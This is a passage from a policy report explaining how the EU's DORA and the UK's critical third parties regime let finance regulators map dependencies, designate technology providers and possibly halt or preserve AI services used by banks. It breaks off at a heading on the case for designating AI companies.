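# How the EU and UK oversee critical technology providers to finance, and whether that lets regulators halt an AI service or keep it running

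## Why finance regulators now oversee technology companies, and who does what

Banks, insurers, payment companies and exchanges rent much of their computing from a small number of technology companies, and until recently finance regulators had no direct authority over those companies. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), better known as the Digital Operational Resilience Act or DORA, has applied since January 2025 and lets financial authorities designate the technology companies that matter most to finance and examine them. The United Kingdom's critical third parties regime does much the same, and the first companies came under it in July 2026. A company designated under either law is a critical provider.

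Both laws exist to keep financial services running when technology fails. They also matter for AI, because financial firms buy AI services from or through these companies. A regulator may one day want to stop such a service quickly, or to prevent someone else from switching it off while banks still depend on it. Whether it can do either depends on what it knows about the service and what the law lets it order.

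### The trouble with sharing a supplier

Outsourcing means paying another company to do work a firm would otherwise do itself, such as processing card payments or storing customer records. Cloud computing is a form of outsourcing in which the provider owns data centres and rents out processing power, storage and ready-made software over a network. Customers such as banks pay for what they use.

Financial firms have good reasons to use outside technology suppliers. *DP3/22*, a 2022 discussion paper from the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), lists lower costs and faster product launches. The regulators also accepted that a cloud service can be more resilient than a bank's own systems, which often run on old technology. Cloud companies can spread data and processing across several regions, and during the Covid-19 pandemic outside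 suppliers helped financial firms move staff to remote working without much disruption.

A technology provider can be a sensible choice for each financial firm and still create a shared risk when many firms choose it. As of 2020 more than 65% of UK firms used the same four companies for cloud infrastructure, according to HM Treasury's *Critical third parties to the finance sector* (2022). Suppose ten banks run their payments on one provider. Each has checked the provider's security, negotiated a decent contract and written a plan for moving to a competitor, so each looks well prepared on its own. If the provider fails, all ten lose payments at once, and all ten plans rely on the same spare capacity at the same competitor. No bank could have foreseen this from its own records, because it does not know what the other nine have bought, and no bank could have fixed it alone.

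The Treasury's argument for stepping in is roughly that a single firm cannot manage a risk that comes from many firms relying on one supplier, especially where nobody can restore or replace the service promptly. DORA's term for this is "ICT concentration risk" (ICT is information and communication technology), which covers dependence on one critical provider, or several related ones, so great that a failure could stop a firm from delivering critical functions or endanger the financial stability of the Union. The European Union's legislators considered rigid caps on such dependence but decided against them for now, mainly to preserve freedom of contract, so the overseers have to work with the concentration that exists.

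### Supervision through the contract

Before these regimes, a regulator could influence a cloud company only through the financial firms that were its customers. UK regulators set rules for banks and insurers on data security, business continuity and exit planning, and the firms had to ensure their contracts with suppliers let them meet those rules. If a regulator doubted a bank's systems, it could commission an independent expert to report on the bank or appoint an investigator, but it had no such power over the bank's supplier.

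This works only if the bank can get what it needs from the supplier, and often it could not. DORA's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs that open an EU law) describe financial firms struggling to negotiate terms that fit their regulatory duties and, in some cases, to enforce audit rights already in their contracts. Many contracts also left firms unable to track the work their suppliers had subcontracted. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, similarly told reporters in July 2021 that providers in a concentrated market could be secretive and withhold information that customers need to monitor risk. "We have seen some of that going on," he said, according to the trade magazine Computing.

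These accounts come from people who were asking for new powers or granting them, so a reader may want to discount them a little. But the case for those powers does not depend on the accounts, because the ten banks in the example would still share one provider even if each had a perfect audit right that the provider honoured without complaint.

### From a warning about cloud to two laws

The UK regime grew out of warnings from the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that looks for threats to the financial system as a whole. According to HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024), the committee had been watching firms' reliance on outside suppliers since 2017 and on cloud providers in particular since 2018. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, also examined cloud use. Its *Third-party dependencies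 in cloud services* (2019) found no immediate risk to financial stability, but warned that firms and authorities might become less able to check whether an outsourced service met its legal obligations.

The pandemic sped up the financial sector's move to the cloud. In the July issue of the Bank of England's *Financial Policy Summary and Record* (2021), the committee observed that financial institutions had been moving faster since the start of 2020, in a market that a few providers dominated. The PRA and FCA had just tightened their rules for firms, but the committee thought that without more direct oversight of the providers, reliance on them "could increase financial stability risks". In the October issue (2021) it went further, calling growing reliance on a small number of providers a threat to stability in the absence of such oversight. It asked for a way to designate critical suppliers,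 for resilience standards and for testing, and noted that some of this would need new legislation.

In July 2021 the committee recognised that there were limits to what financial regulators could do alone, because the providers also serve other sectors and countries. This reservation matters a good deal for AI.

The UK Treasury published its proposal in June 2022, and Parliament passed the Financial Services and Markets Act in 2023. The regulators' final rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bound no provider until the Treasury designated the first ones eighteen months later. By then, AI had become part of the debate. mallowstreet's *Treasury moves to regulate cloud providers* reports that in January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee warned that the UK was unprepared on AI, and that MPs recommended bringing cloud providers under the regime.

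The EU reached the same conclusion, but it had an additional reason to act. National rules on technology risk differed or did not exist, which made it harder for firms to work across borders. In April 2019 the EU's three financial supervisory bodies jointly advised the Commission to strengthen digital resilience across the sector, and in December 2022 the EU adopted DORA under its power to harmonise the single market. Legislators were also concerned about systemic risk, citing a 2020 warning that a cyber incident at any one of about 22,000 financial firms could spread quickly to the whole financial system.

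### The bodies and their tasks

| | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties regime |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Regulation (EU) 2022/2554 | Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, as amended in 2023 |
| Rules in force | 17 January 2025 | 1 January 2025 |
| First designations | List published 18 November 2025 | In effect from 13 July 2026 |
| Designated company | Critical ICT third-party service provider (CTPP) | Critical third party (CTP) |
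| Who designates | The three European Supervisory Authorities | HM Treasury |
| Who oversees the company | A Lead Overseer | Bank of England, PRA and FCA, jointly |
| Who supervises its financial customers | Competent authorities, usually national | Bank of England, PRA and FCA |

The European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) are three agencies: the EBA for banking, EIOPA for insurance and pensions, and ESMA for securities markets. Each CTPP has one of them as its Lead Overseer, which takes charge of examining the company and is chosen according to which sector's firms rely on that company most. The ESAs designated nineteen companies and assigned all of them to the EBA, according to their *Joint Committee Annual Report 2025* (2026). DORA's drafters had expected the selection rule to divide the work evenly among the three agencies.

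Three groups support the Lead Overseer. The Oversight Forum, a committee, prepares decisions, and the Joint Oversight Network coordinates the three agencies. Joint Examination Teams, which include specialists borrowed from national authorities, carry out the examinations. The legislators wanted one team per company because dozens of authorities auditing the same cloud provider separately would have overwhelmed it with requests, and none of them would have had a complete picture.

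The Lead Overseer issues recommendations to the provider, which must follow them or explain why not. The competent authorities still supervise banks and other financial firms. They check whether those firms have dealt with the risks that a recommendation identifies, and can require the firms to do more. They are supposed to leave monitoring of the CTPP to the Lead Overseer. The Lead Overseer therefore knows the provider best, but the competent authorities have the most power over its customers, so anyone who wanted to stop a service quickly would need them all to act together.

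In the UK's more compact arrangement, the Treasury decides which companies to designate, generally on the regulators' advice. The Bank, the PRA and the FCA then oversee those companies together. They already supervise the financial firms that buy these companies' services. The PRA covers the safety and soundness of banks and insurers, the FCA covers conduct and markets, and the Bank covers payment systems and clearing houses. The three regulators can make rules for a CTP, demand information from it and issue directions, which are binding written orders to do or not do something.

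Neither regime turns a technology company into a regulated financial business. In the UK, designation "is not the same as authorisation", according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), and oversight covers only the resilience of what the company provides to UK financial firms. The EU's Lead Overseer has a similarly narrow task, which is to assess whether a provider's risk management and governance are good enough to keep its services to finance resilient, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). Under both regimes, financial firms remain responsible for their own suppliers.

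### How AI reaches a financial firm, and where someone can stop it

Financial firms were already using AI widely two years ago. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that 75% of the firms it surveyed used AI, and that 17% of the uses involved foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reports that outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, up from 17% in 2022, and that nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood it. The top three cloud providers accounted for 73% of all the cloud providers that firms named, while the top three model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers, according to *BoE/FCA*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The supply of models was therefore less concentrated than that of cloud services,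 at least then. The survey covered only 118 firms, and its figures are probably out of date.

The simplest way for a bank to get an AI service is to buy it directly from the company that built the model. The bank signs a contract with that company and sends requests to its systems. A bank can also buy through a cloud provider, which offers a catalogue of models, some made by other companies, alongside its storage and computing. The bank's contract is then with the cloud provider, and the bank may have no dealings with the model's maker. AI can also come as part of other software. For example, a bank may license software that screens payments for fraud and includes a language model, without knowing whose model it is.

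DORA's definition of an ICT service covers digital and data services provided through ICT systems to users on an ongoing basis, which on a plain reading includes all of these. The UK regulators likewise described their approach as technology-neutral. It is harder to determine whether an AI company is important enough to designate.

A halt to an AI service can be blanket or partial. A blanket halt stops the whole service for all or most of its customers at once. A partial halt stops only one function (such as the model's ability to run code unsupervised), one group of customers, or one version of the model while an older version stays up. The difference matters greatly to a finance regulator because a blanket halt of a general-purpose model would also cut off hospitals, retailers and software companies. The UK regulators wrote in 2022 that they would have no responsibility for services to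 other sectors, and DORA's overseers must take care to minimise disruption to customers outside finance.

The effect of an order also depends on who gets it. A regulator might order the provider to stop the service, or it might tell financial firms to stop using it, which leaves it running for everyone else. Sometimes the provider withdraws the service without an order from a finance regulator, because it has found a dangerous fault or because another government has told it to. The finance regulator's concern is then whether banks get enough time to adjust.

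A bank might use one AI model in three ways. Its programmers subscribe to the model directly, its customer-service desk uses it through a cloud provider, and its fraud-screening software has it built in. If only the cloud provider stops offering the model, only the customer-service desk loses access. If a supervisor tells the bank to stop using the model, the bank can cut off access for the programmers and the customer-service desk, but it will miss the fraud screening unless it knows that software contains the model. A halt by the model's maker is the most likely to stop all three uses, though even that may depend on whether the maker controls the copies that other companies run. If the fraud screening stops, the bank has to choose between holding payments and letting them through unchecked.

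Before anyone orders a halt, the regulator needs to know which firms use the service, how they access it, what they use it for, and how long each could manage without it. It would need the same facts after an accidental outage, which is the case both regimes were mainly designed for. Whether the regulator has the authority to act is less certain. Powers meant to keep a service running may or may not allow it to order a shutdown, or to forbid the owner from shutting the service down. It may be able to demand some things of the provider and others only of the banks.

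## Finding out which firms depend on which providers

A supervisor can require a bank to hand over a list of its technology contracts. Authorities in the EU and the UK collect these lists from many firms and combine them to see which firms share a supplier. In the EU, each firm's list is called the register of information, and firms have now filed it twice. The UK's closest equivalent starts in March 2027.

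### What an EU firm records

DORA's chapter *Managing of ICT third-party risk* requires each financial firm to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and to distinguish those that support a "critical or important function". Roughly, a function is critical or important if its failure would seriously damage the firm's finances, services or compliance with the law. At most banks, card payments would qualify but meeting-room bookings would not. Much of what a regulator can later learn depends on this judgement, which each firm makes itself.

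*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* sets the layout, a group of linked tables that all firms fill in the same way. Some tables identify the firm and its group. Others hold the details of each contract and the firm's critical functions, and a reference number ties the entries together. The consultancy Projective Group lists inconsistent reference numbers among the most common errors. If a cloud contract has different numbers in two tables, nobody can tell which function would stop if the cloud service did.

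*Registers of information and notification requirements* (Queng, 2025), an article for the German financial regulator BaFin, says that a financial firm must register only its direct supplier for an ordinary ICT service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also register all the subcontractors that the service relies on. Each company in the chain is ranked by how close it is to the financial firm, starting at 1 for the closest, according to Vixio's *Regulatory Reporting*.

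Firms must also identify each provider by one of two official company codes. If two banks use the same code for a cloud company, a computer can match the entries in their registers even if one bank has misspelled the company's name.

### From the firm to the European authorities

Each firm sends its register to its competent authority once a year, and the authority forwards it to the ESAs. The data describe the contracts in place on 31 December and reach the ESAs on 31 March. (In the first round, in 2025, these dates were 31 March and 30 April.) The ESAs use the combined registers mainly to decide which providers to designate. Queng also expects supervisors to consult them when a provider has an incident, to find the firms that might suffer and warn them early. A regulator considering whether to halt a provider's service would want the same list of firms.

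The list goes out of date, though. Just before each new delivery in March, the newest complete set of registers is fifteen months old, and a bank could easily have added or dropped an AI service in that time. DORA partly remedies this by letting a competent authority request a firm's full register at any time, and by requiring firms to tell the authority in good time about planned contracts for services that support critical or important functions. Neither measure gives the ESAs a current view of the whole Union, because they would still have to wait for every national authority to ask its own firms.

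Early registers were also poor. In a rehearsal in the summer of 2024, some firms left mandatory fields empty, and company codes were often wrong or missing. Results improved across the two real collections that followed, at least for firms supervised by the Dutch markets regulator, AFM. The EBA accepted 40% of their registers in 2025 and 94% in 2026, according to AFM's *DORA-update 7* (2026). AFM says that firms understood the exercise better the second time, and that many paid outside companies to help them complete the register and convert it to the required format. AFM had also set up its system so that firms got the EBA's feedback automatically and could resubmit as often as they needed to.

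An acceptance rate of 94% is encouraging, but it probably reflects correct formatting more than accuracy. Automated checks can catch an empty field or a malformed code, but not the omission of a subcontractor the bank has never heard of, because the file looks valid without it. The figures also cover only the firms AFM supervises.

AFME, the trade association for Europe's wholesale financial markets, reported in *DORA Register of Information* (2025) that its members consistently named the register among their hardest tasks under DORA because it has so many data fields. AFME has an interest in a shorter form, but the complaint is a reason to doubt that firms would welcome more fields about AI.

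### What the first year of incident reports adds

The registers list dependencies but don't show how much trouble each one causes when it fails. Supervisors learn that from incident reports. Under DORA, a financial firm must notify its competent authority within four hours of classifying an ICT incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after learning of it. The firm must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours and a final one within a month.

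The first annual summary, the European Supervisory Authorities' *2025 Report on major ICT-related incidents* (2026), gives a total of 3,383 major incidents in 2025, or 0.18 for each firm subject to DORA. This total overstates the number of separate failures because every affected firm files its own report. If one provider's failure seriously disrupted forty banks, it would normally count as forty incidents. The ESAs point out that small banks in the same group often share systems, so a single fault can produce dozens of entries. The total also misses some affected firms, because the ESAs counted only incidents for which a firm had filed its final report by 5 February 2026, which left out about 15% of those notified.

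Of the 3,383 incidents, 1,056 (just under a third) affected more than one country, and about 8% affected more than ten. The firms traced 29% of the incidents to a failure at a third party. The ESAs' third-party category includes other financial firms and infrastructure providers as well as technology companies, so the 29% is not the share that technology companies caused.

Most of the incidents did little damage. Nearly 60% affected fewer than 1,000 clients, if any, and only 30 disrupted more than a million transactions. In about half the reports, firms put the cost at less than €1,000, though the ESAs suspect that some wrongly left out the cost of staff time. The ESAs think quick detection and containment may explain the limited harm. That seems plausible, but it makes these figures a weak guide to the harm from deliberately halting an AI model. A firm can contain an outage by restoring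 the service, but it would have to manage without a model that somebody meant to keep stopped.

The ESAs are frank about how unevenly firms report:

- Banks and payment companies account for more than three quarters of the incidents, partly because they have had to report major incidents since 2018 under an older payments law.
- One firm that handles market data applied the criteria differently for a long period and pushed up the total for its whole sector.
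- Firms may have under-reported payment incidents because they did not tick every category that applied.
- The reports did not yet go through a full set of automated checks.

The AFM received 65 reports of major incidents in 2025, fewer than it expected, and advised firms to review how they detect and classify incidents. The European Supervisory Authorities therefore warn against treating the number of incidents as a measure of risk.

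AI incidents are also hard to identify in these data. A firm must assign each incident to one or more of five root causes: malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error or an external event. If an AI model began letting fraudulent payments through, the bank would probably choose "system failure", which already covers half of all incidents, so a supervisor could not pick out the AI cases from the categories alone.

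The largest events of 2025 show that failures outside a firm's technology contracts can disrupt its services. When the Spanish and Portuguese power grids failed on 28 April, the data centres of the major banks and insurers kept running on generators. But many customers had no internet connection and could not reach them, and shops' card terminals lost their connection or ran out of battery. A register of ICT contracts does not record dependence on the electricity grid. The ESAs now plan to analyse incident reports together with the registers, which should help them identify incidents that begin at a CTPP.

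### The UK's data

UK regulators currently have less information about which firms depend on which providers. The PRA expects banks to keep a register of their outsourcing arrangements, and firms must notify it of the material ones. Neither the register nor the notifications cover arrangements that do not count as outsourcing, which may include some software licences.

The three UK regulators published final rules to fill this gap on 18 March 2026, and the rules apply from 18 March 2027. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS7/26* (2026) requires banks, insurers and larger credit unions to submit a yearly register of all their material third-party arrangements, including those that are not outsourcing. They must also notify the PRA before entering into or significantly changing such an arrangement. The PRA says notification is not an approval process, and it will probably not reply unless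 it wants more information. The FCA's *PS26/2* (2026) sets parallel rules for the firms it supervises, and the regulators share one set of templates and one place to submit them.

UK firms decide for themselves which arrangements are material, broadly by asking whether a failure would threaten the firm's safety, the financial system or, for insurers, their policyholders. So the UK register will be shorter than the EU's, which covers every ICT contract. A shorter register may be easier to keep accurate, but it will omit any AI tool that a UK bank considers a minor convenience. An EU bank would have to enter the contract for the same tool.

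Like EU firms, UK firms must rank the companies in their supply chains. Three respondents to the consultation opposed this, but the PRA kept the requirement because it wants to find the suppliers that many chains share. One respondent worried that third parties would not provide the information firms need for the form. The PRA answered that firms must take reasonable steps to get it. This is fair to firms, but if those steps fail, the regulator will still lack the supplier's name.

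The UK's new incident rules cover an event that disrupts a service to someone outside the firm or compromises that person's data, if it also threatens the PRA's objectives. Firms should normally report within 24 hours of deciding that an incident meets the threshold, and complete the report within 30 working days of resolving the incident, or 60 if they need longer. They do not have to report near misses, so regulators will not learn from these reports about AI tools that almost did harm.

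Some firms asked the PRA to limit the definition to "unplanned" disruption, but it refused. It thinks planned interruptions will rarely be serious enough to report if their risks are well managed, but a deliberate shutdown of an AI service could still qualify if it did enough damage. DORA's definition does include the word "unplanned", but it means unplanned by the financial firm, so a halt that a provider or a government imposed on a bank would presumably count there too.

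When a disruption begins at a CTP, the PRA will hear from both the CTP and the affected firms. It expects each to know things about the incident that the other does not.

### A fraud tool in the register

Suppose an EU bank licenses fraud-screening software from a specialist vendor. Whenever a payment looks unusual, the software sends the details to an AI model, which returns a judgement on whether the payment is fraudulent. The vendor accesses the model through a cloud provider, which offers it in a catalogue. A fourth company built the model.

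If the bank decides that the software supports a critical function such as payments, it should enter the vendor at rank 1 and the cloud provider at rank 2. The model's maker might come next, at rank 3, depending on how the cloud provider supplies the model. If the maker runs the model on its own systems and answers each request, it looks like a subcontractor. If the cloud provider runs a licensed copy, the vendor could reasonably say that the maker provides no ongoing service to anybody in the chain, and the bank might omit the maker.

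If the bank instead regards the software as a helpful extra, it lists only the vendor for this contract, not the cloud provider or the model's maker.

| What a regulator would want to know | What the bank's register contains | Who could supply the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Who sold the bank the software | The vendor's name and company code | |
| What the software is for | The function it supports, and whether the bank calls it critical | The bank |
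| Which cloud provider is involved | Its name, if the function is critical | The vendor |
| Who built the model | Perhaps its name, if the function is critical | The vendor or the cloud provider |
| Which version of the model is running | Nothing | The vendor or the cloud provider |
| Whether the tool can block a payment without human approval | Nothing | The bank |
| Which payments are waiting for a judgement now | Nothing | The bank or the vendor |
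| How well the bank would cope without the model | At most, that it has an exit plan or another provider in mind | The bank, if it has tested this |

The lack of version information in the registers matters most for a partial halt. If the maker found a dangerous fault in its latest release and wanted to withdraw only that release, a supervisor searching the registers would get the same list of banks as for a blanket halt, because the entries do not show which release each bank uses.

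It is uncertain how common such chains are. The Bank of England and FCA survey of 2024 measured the share of AI uses that came from outside providers, so a supervisor cannot work out from it how many firms depend on a given model, or which ones. Many of the firms said they only partly understood their AI, so they would probably need their vendor's help to complete an entry like this one.

### Predicting the harm of a halt

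Suppose the supervisors search all the registers for the model's maker and find forty banks. That number is a minimum, because the search will miss banks that classed the software as non-critical and banks whose vendor never named the maker. Searching for the vendor instead would find more banks, but only if the supervisors already knew which vendors had built the model into their products.

The forty entries would still hide large differences in how much each bank depends on the model. One bank might use it to write a short summary of each suspicious payment for a human investigator, who would work more slowly without it. Another might let the model release or block payments by itself at night, with nobody on duty who could take over if it stopped. Both banks could enter the same vendor, function and ranks.

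The harm also depends on how all forty banks respond. DORA requires firms to have exit plans and contingency measures for services that support critical or important functions, and to test the plans. A bank that could return to its old rule-based screening within an hour would lose little. But if most of the forty plan to switch to a second model from the same cloud provider, those plans would all fail if the cloud provider itself stopped. Supervisors might spot this in the registers, but only if the banks had already signed contracts for the second model rather than just written it into a plan.

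So the register gives a rough minimum for the number of banks a halt would reach and the functions it would affect, but very little information about how bad the effect would be at each bank. Supervisors can still use it to identify which banks to ask. DORA lets a competent authority demand any further information it needs to supervise a firm, so the authorities could ask the forty banks how much their tools do unsupervised and how long they could manage without them. Getting reliable answers might take several days, which is tolerable when a provider announces a withdrawal months ahead but probably too slow if a model is already malfunctioning.

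## Choosing which providers to designate, and whether AI companies qualify

Finance regulators gain direct authority over a technology company only after it is designated. Until then, the EU's Lead Overseer cannot examine the company and the UK regulators cannot give it a direction, however many banks depend on it. The ESAs choose providers in the EU largely by counting the firms that rely on them, while the UK Treasury judges how much damage a provider's failure could do. The EU's first list and the UK's first two rounds of designations include no company whose main business is building AI models.

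### The EU's criteria and thresholds

DORA gives the ESAs four criteria for deciding whether a provider is critical:

- how badly a large-scale failure of the provider would affect financial services, given the number of financial firms it serves and the value of their assets;
- how important those firms are to the financial system, and in particular how many of them authorities already class as systemically important;
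- how far firms rely on the provider for critical or important functions, whether they buy from it directly or reach it through a subcontract;
- how hard the provider would be to replace, either because there are few real alternatives or because moving data and work elsewhere would be slow, costly or risky.

Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502 turns these criteria into a two-step test. The ESAs first screen providers with mostly numerical measures. The two main thresholds are both 10%, one for the share of financial firms whose critical or important functions the provider supports and the other for the share of assets those firms hold. The ESAs also consider whether the customers include systemically important institutions and whether customers could switch providers. They then look more closely at the providers that pass the screen, assessing factors that are harder to measure,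 such as how severe the loss of the service would be.

A provider can be widely used without being critical. If every bank in Europe used the same chatbot to draft emails, its maker would probably still score close to zero on both thresholds, because few banks would classify drafting emails as a critical or important function.

According to EIOPA's *European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the ESAs began the first round by collecting the registers of information. They then assessed the providers with the competent authorities and notified those they judged critical. Under DORA, a provider then has six weeks to send a reasoned reply, which the ESAs must consider before they decide. The ESAs published the first list on 18 November 2025. If they publish in November again, their data will be nearly eleven months old, so a model that banks adopted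 quickly in the spring would not count until the following year's list.

Under DORA, the ESAs also cannot designate a financial firm that supplies technology to other financial firms, a company that serves only its own group, a provider already under certain central-bank oversight arrangements, or one that works in a single member state for firms active only there. An independent AI company selling across Europe would rarely fall under these exclusions. But a bank that built its own model and supplied it to the rest of its group through a subsidiary would stay outside the regime, however much the group depended on the model.

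A company that the ESAs have left off the list can apply to join it, and the ESAs then have six months to decide. An AI developer might apply if it expected designation to reassure customers, or preferred dealing with one Lead Overseer to answering similar questions from many national authorities.

The nineteen companies on the first list include large cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle), telecoms companies such as Orange and Deutsche Telekom, and data-centre operators such as Equinix. The list also includes IT services companies such as Accenture and Capgemini, the business software company SAP, and the market-data suppliers Bloomberg and LSEG. Google and Microsoft develop AI models themselves, and the large cloud companies sell models made by others, so the list already covers part of the AI market, although OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it.

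The ESAs must update the list every year. Eight months after publication, it still had nineteen providers, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026).

### The Treasury's judgement

Under section 312L of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, in the chapter *Critical third parties*, the UK Treasury may designate a provider only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption in the provider's services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The test has no numerical thresholds. The Treasury can consider the services one at a time or together, so a company with several moderately important products might qualify even if no single product would be enough.

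The Treasury must consider how material the provider's services are to activities essential to the UK economy or to financial stability and confidence, wherever those activities take place. It must also consider the number and type of financial firms the provider serves, so a company that supplied three clearing houses could qualify with far fewer customers than one that supplied small insurers. Section 312L does not mention substitutability, but the Treasury could hardly judge whether a failure would threaten stability without considering how quickly customers could switch to an alternative.

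Most cases should start with a recommendation from the regulators, although HM Treasury can act without one. The Treasury then writes to the provider, which usually has three months to respond, and decides within about three months after that. It expects the whole process to take around six months. The Treasury designates a provider by making regulations, which neither House of Parliament has to debate or approve. The regulators can later recommend removing a designation, and the Treasury would follow a similar procedure.

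Six months is reasonable for a cloud company that has served banks for a decade, but it would be too slow if an AI model began to malfunction at many banks and the Treasury had not yet designated its maker. The Treasury has said some cases may move faster, and a designation can take effect the day after it makes the regulations. But it must first consult the regulators and give the provider written notice and a reasonable period to reply. The regulators could not count on gaining authority over an AI company during an incident, so in practice the Treasury would have to designate the company beforehand.

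The Treasury designates a company rather than a service, but it also tells the company which of its services it considers material. More detailed rules apply to those services, as Linklaters' *UK lays out six month process to choose critical third parties* explains. So if the Treasury considered a cloud company's storage and computing material but not its AI models, the more detailed rules would not apply to the models. The regulators review the choice of services periodically and could add the models later.

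### The nine UK designations

The first four designations took effect on 13 July 2026, and the Treasury announced five more on 17 November.

| Designated company | What it mainly supplies to finance | Round |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Google Cloud EMEA Limited | Cloud computing | July 2026 |
| Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | Cloud computing and software | July 2026 |
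| Oracle Corporation UK Limited | Cloud computing and databases | July 2026 |
| BlackRock Financial Management, Inc. | Aladdin, a platform for managing investments | November 2026 |
| Bloomberg L.P. | Market data and trading tools | November 2026 |
| Bottomline Technologies Limited | Payment software | November 2026 |
| Broadridge Financial Solutions Limited | Trade processing and investor communications | November 2026 |
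| Form3 UK Limited | Payment processing | November 2026 |

The legal names matter because a designation binds one company within a larger group. In a July letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, the Treasury said that providers consist of many entities and that it had tried to identify the most relevant one (quoted in HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime*, 2026). With an AI company, the entity that signs contracts with British banks might not be the one that trains the model or decides when to withdraw it, so the Treasury would have to decide which of them to designate.

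The November round shows that the Treasury is willing to designate specialist suppliers as well as general-purpose cloud companies. BlackRock's Aladdin has provided investment technology to financial institutions for more than twenty years, as Wraight reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (2026). The designated BlackRock and Bloomberg companies are also American, so a developer's being based in California would not by itself prevent designation in the UK. (The EU handles foreign companies differently, by requiring a CTPP from outside the Union to set up a subsidiary there.)

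Form3 is probably the most useful precedent for AI. It runs its payment service on several cloud providers so that payments continue if one fails. The Treasury designated Form3 despite this backup and the existing oversight of the largest cloud providers. So a company that depends on designated cloud providers can be critical in its own right. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that rents its computing from Amazon or Microsoft, if enough financial firms depend on that developer.

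UK law doesn't limit how many providers the Treasury can designate, but the Treasury expects the total to stay small. It said so again in November, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*.

### One AI company, sold two ways

How an AI company sells its model can determine whether the ESAs notice it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the EU has 1,000 financial firms, all banks, with total assets of €10 trillion. A developer's model supports critical or important functions, such as fraud screening, at 140 of them, which together hold €3 trillion.

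In the first version, all 140 banks buy the model directly from the developer and list the developer in their registers as a direct supplier. The ESAs find that it supports critical or important functions at 14% of banks, which hold 30% of assets, so the developer exceeds both 10% thresholds.

In the second version, the same banks use the same model for the same work, but they buy it from a designated cloud provider. Each bank enters the cloud provider as its direct supplier and must decide whether the developer is a subcontractor. Suppose 60 banks, holding €0.8 trillion, list the developer as a subcontractor, and the other 80 leave it out because they assume that the cloud provider runs a licensed copy.

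| | Sold directly | Sold through the cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| Banks that depend on the model | 140 | 140 |
| Banks that list the developer | 140 | 60 |
| Share of all banks | 14% | 6% |
| Assets of the banks that list it | €3 trillion | €0.8 trillion |
| Share of all assets | 30% | 8% |
| Exceeds both 10% thresholds | Yes | No |

The banks depend on the developer as much as before, but it now falls below both thresholds. DORA requires the ESAs to count reliance through subcontracting as well as direct reliance, so the undercount would come from what the banks had entered in their registers, not from a gap in the law. The ESAs could correct the figure by asking the cloud provider, which is already under oversight, how many banks use the model. But they would need some reason to suspect that the registers were incomplete.

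The 80 banks might also be right. If the cloud provider runs its own copy of the model, the developer could suffer a long outage without affecting them, so for continuity they depend only on the cloud provider. But the developer might be the only company able to repair a fault in the model, and its licence might allow it to make the cloud provider stop offering the model. A regulator considering a deliberate halt would care about both abilities, but a register might not record either.

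Passing the screen would not guarantee designation either. In the first version, the ESAs might find that most of the 140 banks could switch to a rival model within a few days, and decide that the developer was not critical.

The UK Treasury would face the same incomplete information but would not be bound by a threshold. It could designate the developer based on the 60 banks it knew about, if it thought their difficulties could threaten confidence in the system. This gives the Treasury more freedom to deal with a fast-growing AI company, but also makes the outcome harder for the company to predict.

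### Whether to designate AI companies

In the UK, Parliament's Treasury Committee has pressed hardest for designation. In November 2025 it questioned Lucy Rigby, then the minister responsible for financial services. John Grady, one of the MPs, suggested that the Bank of England and the FCA were monitoring AI for now and would step in if something went wrong. Rigby agreed and said the existing rules were the right approach because they are flexible and apply to any technology, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025). She also said the Treasury would designate the first CTPs within a year, as long as the regulators made recommendations, as Financial Institutions News' *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties* reports.

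In its report of 20 January 2026, the Treasury Committee called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*. The committee also wanted the Bank and the FCA to run stress tests for market shocks that AI might cause. The MPs could not understand why the Treasury had been "so slow to use the new powers at its disposal", as quoted in Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026).

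In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the claim that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. Her denial is hard to reconcile fully with the evidence from Rigby, who had accepted a description that sounds much like waiting and seeing. The two may have meant different things, because a regulator can actively study AI while holding off on new rules or designations.

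In its April reply, the Treasury did not commit to designating any AI company. It argued that financial firms already have to manage the risks of the technology they use, including AI, and said it was gathering evidence on possible designations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It expected to make its first decisions by the end of 2026.

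It kept to that timetable for cloud providers but not for AI companies, which the committee had also asked it to designate. Meg Hillier, who chairs the committee, welcomed the July designations and said "there may come a time" when the government needs to consider specific AI firms. Her statement was much milder than the committee's demand for action by the end of the year. One possible explanation is that the first four companies designated already sell a large share of the AI that banks use, so designating them partly met the committee's request.

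#### The case for designation

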